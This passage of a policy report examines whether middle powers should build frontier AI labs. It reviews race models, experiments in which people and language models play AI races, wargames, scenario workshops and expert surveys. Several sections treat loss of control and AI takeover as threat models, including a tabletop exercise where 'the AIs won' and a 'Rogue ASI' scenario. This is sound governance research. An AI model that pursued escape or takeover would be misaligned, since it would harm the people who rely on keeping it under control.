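The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

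s = µ/(en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A wide range of capabilities increases it, because skimping on precautions then rarely changes who wins.

Surprisingly, information increases the risk. If each team knows its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and it keeps only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows (s equals the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1). The table applies the formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2.

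| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

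This result is weaker evidence against a Korean or French lab than it looks, because the model draws every new team's capability from the same range as the others', making it as likely as any of them to be the best. When capabilities are public, a newcomer that ranks third or tenth has no effect, because the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. A newcomer that reached second place would shorten that lead and increase the danger. The public case is probably closest to today's industry, where anyone can compare released models, although labs hide their internal ones.

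Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. For middle powers that are determined to build, this favours one shared lab over several national ones, provided merging doesn't make the shared lab strong enough to become the runner-up.

### What a lab leaves out of its calculation

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the incentive to hurry. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable, uses 5% for safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

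In the model, the danger rises with a system's capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. With Gan's figures, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. Delay therefore helps, even though people live with each dangerous system for longer. If the labs learned nothing about safety in the meantime, delay would increase the risk.

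A lab's decision to accept one more month of delay depends on five quantities:

- V, the value of a month, is the amount by which a month's delay by every lab would lower the cumulative hazard. One percentage point of hazard is roughly one point of catastrophe probability when the total is small.
- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of its payoff a lab loses by receiving it a month later.
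- k measures how much a head start helps. At k = 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- p is the share of the labs' combined final value that goes to the winner as a prize.

Each lab causes 1/N of the industry's hazard, so if one lab waits a month, the hazard falls by only V/N. The waiting lab loses r through discounting and k(N − 1)p/N through worse odds of winning the prize. It therefore waits only if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

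V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

If all the labs had to wait together, their relative positions would not change and the full benefit would count, so the condition for waiting would be V ≥ r. With three labs, r = 0.25%, k = 0.075 and p = 0.5, a month's wait must remove 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, of hazard to be worthwhile for a racing lab, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

| Competitors | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
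|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 10.6% or more | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The prize share p is 0.6 with two labs and 0.43 with four, because each lab adds some value of its own that doesn't depend on winning. Research stops at 95% because the other 5% goes to safety.

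The row for three racing labs is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose k so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The other rows are results that depend on this starting point. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25%, three racing labs need a month to remove only 1.7% of hazard, and the contest for the prize explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of k makes the labs choose the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5–10%, although the surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

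### One more lab

Most of the change between two labs and three comes from the share of the hazard that each lab takes into account, rather than from the prize. Arriving a month earlier is worth 2.5% of its payoff to a lab with one rival and 2.75% to a lab with two, but the share of the hazard it takes into account falls from half to a third. This is because Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same for any number of labs. When a fourth lab enters, each of the first three therefore becomes less dangerous even if its pace doesn't change.

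A new lab in Paris would not make the labs in California safer, so Gan's alternative version describes a middle power's decision better. It fixes the hazard of each lab at a third of the original total, and the condition becomes

V ≥ 3r + 3k(1 − 1/N)p.

The hazard reduction a lab needs is then about 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three labs, each has slightly less reason to hurry because the prize is a smaller part of the total value. The probability of catastrophe still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, because more labs could cause one. This version still supports the case against new frontier labs, but the danger comes mainly from the newcomer's own models and less from its rivals hurrying.

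Open source reverses the result. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, so each lab would take the whole hazard into account when deciding how fast to go. The condition becomes V ≥ r, as under the common rule, and the labs slow to the same pace.

This doesn't mean that Mistral slows the race by publishing its weights. One lab's release doesn't create a shared frontier, and weights reveal much less than complete research findings. Gan adds that delays in publishing, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken the effect. The model includes only one catastrophe, loss of control, so it leaves out the risk that criminals misuse the published findings.

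### A late entrant

The labs in Gan's model are equal, but a middle power's lab would almost certainly start behind. The model's prize formula can account for this by giving each lab a weight that shrinks with its delay. A lab's chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose two leaders arrive together and a newcomer arrives 12 months later. With k = 0.075, each leader has a weight of 1 and the newcomer has exp(−0.075 × 12), or 0.41. The newcomer's chance of winning is 0.41/2.41, about 17%. If it arrives 24 months late, its weight is 0.17 and its chance is about 8%.

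This calculation uses Gan's model but is not a finding of the paper. It does not give the leaders' response, which would require solving the model again with unequal labs. The formula does give the leaders' incentive before anyone reacts. With only two labs, arriving a month earlier improves a leader's odds of the prize by an amount worth 2.25% of its payoff. Adding a rival raises that figure only slightly, to 2.34% if the rival is two years behind, 2.43% if it is one year behind, and 2.5% if it is equal to the leaders.

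The results also depend heavily on k. If k were twice as large, the newcomer's chance would be about 8% at 12 months and 1% at 24. The prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership, which a late company may still win if customers switch to its products. If the first lab to build superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lab two years behind would have almost no chance, and the leaders would have little reason to worry about it.

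A lab that is behind may also choose to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can hasten the use of risky AI but can also delay it, because a firm can learn from its rivals' dangerous experiments instead of running its own. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar.

### Competitors that share a fixed supply

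In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. In this model, as the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed and the danger rises. The fixed pool fits a middle power's lab better if chips are the scarce input, and Gan's model fits better if electricity is.

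Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) only when there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

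In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above a critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Countries that host or supply labs, for example with a data centre in the Gulf, could therefore reduce or increase risk depending on how many firms are already competing. Nobody knows the critical number, so the model can't be used to tell which applies today.

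This is also the most encouraging model for a government that wants to build AI, because a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can lead private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is already pursuing something similar. The public project presumably needs a real chance of winning, since firms otherwise have no reason to react to it.

Gan is less optimistic about restraint by one lab. When one of three equal labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring if it applied to everyone. The restrained lab was already a leader, whereas a new careful lab would add a competitor. Gan doesn't calculate whether the new lab's example would outweigh the added competition.

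### When competitors can slow down together

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g. There is no risk while the better of the two firms' models stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, a catastrophe can end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far ahead of safety the model is. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own model improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's model improves, with α larger than β.

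Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of permanent racing in one number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint restraint is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, the reverse is true. Between these limits, either can occur, depending on what the firms expect of each other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a smaller danger can sustain restraint.

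*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contradicts the conclusion that a severe shared danger can stop a race. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a competitor can reduce the danger by holding back. In the model where the race can stop, a leader can reduce it by pausing, at least for a while. A competitor that expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway has no such reason to stop.

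In this model, only the leading AI system creates risk, so a firm that is behind adds none while it catches up. In the restrained equilibrium, the follower works at full speed and the leader may pause until they are level, after which both advance no faster than safety progresses. This equilibrium holds only if safety isn't too far behind, because otherwise the leader would lose too much by waiting. A middle power could cite this result in defence of catching up, but the model has only one leader, whereas a national lab would face several.

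Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its internal models for a time L can race undetected and build a lead of L(1 − g). If L is six months and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep holding back only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the labs, like those Burnham has in mind, could shorten this delay. But an evaluator would have to tell the rival lab what it found, and labs may not agree to that.

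Armstrong's model implies the opposite about information because each team chooses its safety level only once. A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to take fewer precautions, but it can't respond later if the rival breaks a promise. Publishing capability scores and checking compliance with an agreement could therefore have different effects.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If every firm can immediately see when a rival stops, and each knows that the others are rational, they all stop by a certain level of technology. This result holds for any number of firms. But if two firms each have too much doubt about whether the other would ever stop, both race until disaster strikes.

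Extra competitors could make a general halt much less likely, even if each newcomer is trustworthy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each rival has an independent 90% chance of being willing to stop. A lab with one rival can be 90% confident that its rival would match its restraint. With four rivals, the chance that all of them would stop is only 66%. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm may wait for its rival to stop first.

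### Races between unequal states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between states, rather than companies, to develop new technologies such as AI for military and political uses. One state can start behind the other. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by chance in every period. A state can use the technology at once or wait until it understands it better. Until it reaches the third level and can use the technology safely, the most powerful version it can make is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster.

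In a model of a race between two states, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, the level of enmity, which is always less than 1. A state that is far behind gives up, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A laggard is dangerous when enmity is high and it is close enough to win by cutting corners. If it catches up, it can become more careful, because it can then get the same performance with less risk. A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one when both enmity and the laggard's chance of success are high. Otherwise it is usually more dangerous.

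Stafford and colleagues give the example that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might. Most countries with serious AI programmes are American allies, and they would dislike an American victory much less than China would. Allied models should therefore add less pressure than equally good models from a hostile state. The June cut-off may have weakened this effect by making allies more afraid of dependence.

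Dutch and Japanese export controls on chipmaking equipment help to keep China behind the United States. In this model, that lowers the risk if China falls so far behind that it gives up, but may raise it if China stays close enough to gamble. The second possibility deserves attention because the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. Stafford and colleagues discuss whether middle powers should help a laggard or a leader, but think that reducing enmity through shared institutions may work better.

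With three states, the safest arrangement again depends on enmity and the laggards' chances. One leader and two laggards are safest when either factor is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two equal leaders and one laggard can be safest. This last arrangement resembles the United States and China with a middle power behind them, although the three states in the model are otherwise alike.

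A laggard might also agree not to compete. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's discoveries in other areas. When the rewards of leadership are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A middle power with a credible AI programme might therefore get better terms than one with none, which gives it some reason to start a programme it would be willing to give up.

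### When labs spend safety on speed

Middle powers that test models or fund safety research hope to make AI less dangerous without joining the race. In Gan's model this lowers risk, but the labs offset part of the benefit by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the probability falls only to 66%. If every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs put all the rest into capability research and the probability is still 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord to lower risk only through safety effort, because it sets no limit on speed.

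In Stafford and colleagues' model, better safety can do net harm. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful technology if the chance of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Above about 20%, they can settle on using safer versions or waiting. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall danger, and only large improvements are certain to help.

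This argument applies most clearly to research that makes a dangerous step look acceptable. It applies less to the flaws that British testers found in Anthropic's safeguards, since stopping users from getting help with biological weapons doesn't obviously make it safer for the company to train a larger model.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models describe companies that want profits. States also care about security, jobs and prestige, and they can tax a lab, close it or refuse to sell it machines. Models of states usually have only two players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, includes only the United States and China. None of the models described here includes two great powers and a weaker ally of one of them, which is the case that matters most for South Korea, Japan or Britain.

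The models also differ on who suffers from a mistake. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes that a disaster in Armstrong's model harms every team equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that ignored safety. Stafford and colleagues tried both assumptions and got similar results, so the choice between them may matter less than the number and strength of the competitors.

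Nobody has measured enmity, trust, the value of the prize or the hazard of an extra lab. Laboratory experiments can test how people react to a rival, but they can't measure these quantities. The direction of a model's result is therefore more useful than its size, though even the direction can change with the assumptions, as it does for the effects of information and better safety.

The largest omission is what the winner does afterwards. With one lab, Gan's condition reduces to V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule, so a monopolist would develop AI slowly and carefully. Gan does not count any harm from leaving that much power with one company or government, though fear of that harm is often why people want middle powers to build frontier models.

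## Experiments, wargames, scenarios and surveys

Formal models show what competitors would do if they calculated their interests correctly. Researchers have also put people, including government officials, and language models into simulated AI races and crises to see how they behave. These exercises can reveal reactions that formal models leave out, but few include a middle power.

### A race between two people

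In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

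Unsafe development also earned more points in every round. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4 points instead of 1, and against an unsafe rival 2 instead of 0.6. The company that got furthest won a prize of 100 points, and companies that tied split it. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

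The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race if both players make the same choice throughout.

| Player's choice / rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe / safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe / unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, so a pattern of both playing safe or both playing unsafe can last. Real players had more options because they could switch between rounds. At 90%, for example, a player facing a constantly unsafe rival could play safe once, fall slightly behind and then play unsafe with no risk of a setback, which would earn about 17 points.

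Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, that people would play more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk, measured before the race, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% version later because their theory predicted a clearer difference at a lower risk.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. For a player who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This may be a sensible response, since the table shows that matching an unsafe rival often gives a better result.

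The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of playing unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate leaned slightly the other way, with players who were ahead playing unsafe more often. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

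### From pairs of people to countries

The result matters for middle powers because all of them trail the frontier. If falling behind makes competitors careless, a Korean or French lab might take more risks than an American one, and the leading labs might take similar risks if that lab came close enough to worry them.

But the game gives a trailing company an unusually good reason to gamble. Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, so a losing company is never harmed by its unsafe moves. A country, by contrast, would suffer from losing control of its own AI system even if another country had a better one. The game also leaves out shared harm, since one company's setback never hurts the other.

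Two strangers playing for points are a poor substitute for governments. About 44% of the participants were South African and 11% Polish, but they represented companies, not countries. A government decides over months, with ministries that disagree and voters who may object, which could make it more careful. But psychologists have often found that groups compete harder than individuals in games like the prisoner's dilemma, so states might race more than these pairs did.

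The players also had no way to leave the race. Japan can instead sell equipment to the leader, Britain can test the leader's models, and either can buy access to them. Because the players could choose only how recklessly to build, the game can't show whether a country that falls behind would build at all.

### Language models with more rivals

Researchers can add competitors cheaply by having language models play instead of people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 180 such races with two small OpenAI models. Each race had three to five companies, all played by the same model. The table gives the share of unsafe decisions.

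| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Unsafe play was more common with four companies than with three, but less common with five than with four, so these races don't support a simple rule that more competitors mean more danger. They don't refute it either, because adding a company also changed the payoffs. If everyone played safe, each company gained a third of a point per round with three companies, broke even with four, and lost 0.2 points with five. The experiment also had no matching races with two companies, so it can't test the step from two labs to three, which had the largest effect in Gan's model.

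The choice of language model mattered far more than the number of companies. In the two-player game, GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 17% of the first five rounds, Claude Opus 5 in 33%, people in 56% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 83%. Changing one sentence in the prompt about the company executive's attitude to risk could have an even larger effect. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so an experimenter could get almost any result by choosing the model and prompt.

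A model can also play without keeping track of the game, so a sensible-looking series of moves is not evidence that it understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. Larger models may well do better.

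The language model results also show why the effect of falling behind is hard to study. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. With a bold executive, it played unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurs because unsafe moves put a company in front, so the leaders include many companies that were already playing unsafe. The human data have the same problem, since winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. A better experiment would place players ahead or behind at random.

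### Wargames about Washington and Beijing

Wargames use fewer players but give them more realistic choices, letting them negotiate, spy, threaten and change their minds. The defence website War on the Rocks argues that when a game runs only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why players reach their decisions. The outcomes alone are therefore poor evidence of what would really happen.

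In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about an AI race, players run the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In 43 games over four years, facilitators saw players make international agreements and then struggle to keep them. Governments also found it hard to bring companies' interests into line with their own, and cybersecurity and sudden crises often changed the course of a game. These are mostly the facilitators' impressions, and the game's rules affected what players could do.

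No middle power is among the main players, so the 43 games provide little evidence about what a middle power would do. Players who strike a deal between Washington and Beijing don't have to account for a third government that rejects it, sells equipment to one side or offers to inspect both.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended how the US government should respond. An exercise like this can improve planning in Washington, but it can't show whether allies would follow those plans.

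The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise has included a player for Europe. In one session, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than most people expect. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another session, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. China had much less leverage than the United States, and a middle power would have even less. However, the AI player draws the AI's goals partly at random, so luck may explain some of the difference.

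### When a government's own model causes the crisis

The best exercises for studying middle powers took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

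The crisis involves FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer has public money and political support. Criminals use the model for a wave of cyberattacks. In the second half, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Ministers can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer before this release, but that no longer helps once criminals can download the alternative.

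The officials found it hard to act against a company their government had promoted, because doing so meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. They also had no reliable way to measure the model's risks, so they depended on the developer's assessment, which might be biased.

This is one of the clearest arguments against combining the roles of builder and regulator, because the conflict arises even if the national lab never speeds up a foreign one. The exercise can't show how often a government would give way, since its designers wrote the conflict into the scenario. But France's defence of Mistral during the AI Act negotiations suggests the conflict is realistic, and South Korea and Canada could face it too.

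Public money can also give a government more control. Participants in the discussions identified funding and procurement as ways to make a developer share information. A state that buys a company's products can also require safety tests in the contract. This works better if officials set the requirement before a crisis, while they can still choose another supplier.

The second half shows the limits of one country's control, since France could require tests of a French model and still face attacks from a foreign open-weight one. Participants wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiations were too slow once the attacks had begun. They also wanted technical staff who could evaluate models independently, reviews of how exposed national infrastructure was, and agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis. Without such thresholds, participants spent time debating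 what they were facing instead of responding to it. A country needs all of these measures even if it never trains a frontier model.

### Five futures in Ottawa

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, the government department that supports the prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030.

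| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as now, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, below human level overall and mostly controllable | People gradually lose influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Very fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
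| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction |

The effect of a second country building superintelligence depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled. If it can, the second country could stop the first from dominating everyone else, but the two might then go to war. If it cannot, a second builder would only add another chance of disaster. People who disagree about whether middle powers should build may therefore be disagreeing about whether developers can keep advanced AI under control.

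The organisers wrote the workshop's scenarios beforehand and chose them to highlight neglected dangers, so the workshop didn't test which future is most likely. Still, security officials from a middle power spent a day on loss of control and global tyranny, so these concerns aren't limited to people in AI labs.

The report recommends preventing anyone from developing human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process judges the risk tolerable. If the leading powers won't cooperate yet, it advises other governments to lay the groundwork for agreements that those powers could join later. That advice suits a country with diplomats and technical experts but no frontier lab, though it doesn't explain how to make an unwilling power join.

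### Carnegie's four worlds

In October 2026 Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil published four scenarios for the Carnegie Endowment to examine how middle powers should protect their own interests. The scenarios combine the speed of frontier progress with the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top models are than cheap substitutes such as open-source ones.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
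|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, labs have learned to prevent distillation and protect their research from competitors, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. American models pull far ahead of Chinese ones, and their military and hacking abilities give Washington a reason to restrict them. Allied government agencies might get special access, but the public would not. Winter-Levy and colleagues think that a supply-chain chokepoint, or another form of mutual dependence, may be some countries' best chance of keeping access.

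This strategy could protect a country without making AI any safer. If the Netherlands promised to keep selling lithography machines in return for access to the best models, it would help American labs get more chips. The deal would reduce catastrophic risk only if the Dutch also asked for something like independent testing or a limit on the speed of AI development, and they might get less access if they did.

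In the other fast world, Transform or Die, powerful AI is cheap and spreads quickly, so a country would gain little from building its own model. Criminals would have powerful AI too, and the country would have little time to strengthen its defences and help workers and companies adapt. In Adopt for Advantage, using AI is also a better strategy than building it, but governments have longer to learn from mistakes.

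Tiered Access is probably the scenario in which middle powers would be most tempted to build their own frontier models. Cheap models would be much worse than the best ones, so countries with poor access to the best would be at a disadvantage. The frontier would also move slowly enough for a patient state to hope to catch up. A state that succeeded could become the close competitor that raises risk in several formal models. Giving allies generous access might prevent that, but more people could then misuse the AI models.

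Where the world sits on the grid today depends on how one measures the gap. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading proprietary one, or 31 points on the index that Raschka uses. If progress on the index were twice as fast, the same delay would mean a gap of about 62 points. Cheap models could stay the same number of days behind while falling further behind in ability. Winter-Levy and colleagues warn that the grid's two variables aren't fully independent and that the world may move from one scenario to another.

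Because governments can't know which future they will face, the three authors advise them to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous possibilities. Governments that wait for certainty may also act too late. Taiwan became essential to AI because it invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could have known how much they would matter. But Taiwan was chosen as an example because its investment succeeded, and it isn't compared with countries whose industrial investments failed.

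### What experts and the public think

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) reports a survey of more than 350 foreign policy experts from around the world. The experts used sliders from 0 to 100 to predict how concentrated frontier AI capabilities would be in 2035 and how coherent AI governance would be.

The experts disagreed sharply about how concentrated frontier AI development would be. Forty-six percent expected only two or three actors to be able to develop frontier models, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only 10% chose a middle score, between 40 and 60. A world in which South Korea, France and a few others had joined the United States and China would presumably fall in that range, so few experts seem to expect it. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions,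 because the frontier moves and the experts may differ on what counts as frontier AI spreading.

Respondents agreed much more about governance. Over 80% scored its coherence below 50, and the average score was 32. More than 70% thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. However, 43% expected a treaty to concentrate capabilities, perhaps because they were thinking of nuclear arms control. Some middle powers might therefore see a treaty as a way for the leading powers to exclude everyone else.

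More than 60% also expected that a serious accident or the nationalisation of a frontier lab would concentrate capabilities. Over 65% thought that a major open-source release or a coalition of Global South countries that pooled compute would spread them. These predictions about who will have frontier AI don't show whether the experts thought a wider spread would be safer. Expertise in foreign policy also doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting AI.

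Opinion polls can show which policies voters want, but not whether those policies would work. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Sixty percent supported outlawing "smarter than human" AI models, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. These answers suggest that a British government could regulate frontier AI without losing much public support. They are weaker evidence that the public would support Britain acting alone, because a British ban could stop Google DeepMind's work in London but not its work in California. Support might also fall if people thought they would lose access to better medical or office software.

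## Strategic arguments for and against stronger middle powers

Britain can't ban AI work in California, so British voters who want safer AI depend partly on their government's ability to persuade others. A stronger Britain would be more persuasive, but its strength might also create dangers. In a 2026 essay, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, considered this problem for middle powers in general. The essay's author lives in Britain and admits to being biased, but still found serious points on both sides.

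### One failure or many

The case for stronger middle powers starts from the premise that any government can fail, for instance by sliding into dictatorship. If the United States alone had superintelligence, an American failure could become permanent for everyone. If other countries stayed strong enough to resist, some people would still live under better governments. Forethought adds that many middle-power democracies look more robust than American democracy.

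Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five powerful countries has an independent 10% chance of failing badly. The chance that all five fail is 0.001%, and the chance that at least one fails is 41%. Five strong countries are therefore much safer than one if tyranny becomes global only when all of them succumb to it, but much more dangerous if a single careless country is enough to release a pathogen or lose control of a superintelligence. Real countries would often fail together because they have similar politics or train their models in similar ways, which would shrink both the benefit and the harm.

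Forethought's list of drawbacks fits this arithmetic. It includes war, a race to develop dangerous technology, and weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered pathogens, which become harder to control as more countries can make them.

But a country can resist domination without a frontier model. A nuclear deterrent, a chip industry or a large manufacturing base would help, and none of these adds another AI system that could escape control. Forethought recommends that middle powers keep or build all three where possible, and advises them against developing frontier AI because they would struggle to catch up. The risk of tyranny is therefore a much better reason to want strong countries than to want more frontier labs.

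### Would they bargain for restraint?

Middle powers could also press Washington and Beijing to slow AI development. For this to work, they would have to want restraint, have something the great powers need, and use that leverage for restraint rather than for something else. Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips clearly provide leverage, but it is much less clear that governments would use it for safety. When allies lost access to two American models in June, they asked for it back, and none is known to have asked for slower development.

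Forethought expects middle powers to defend American democracy, because they want a reliable ally, and to defend competition between AI companies, because they want cheap AI. But wanting cheap AI is in tension with wanting caution, since the companies competing on price are also racing each other. Forethought also hopes that talks with more participants would produce more ethical agreements, because each country has to justify its demands in terms that others can accept. That may be true of the agreements that countries reach, but with more participants, more governments can refuse to sign.

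The argument about independent evaluators has better evidence, since British testers have found flaws in American safeguards. Skilled researchers can also reduce risk if they leave an American lab for a testing institute, where they add a check on that lab. If they join a new frontier lab instead, they take training methods with them.

### Countries with little left to lose

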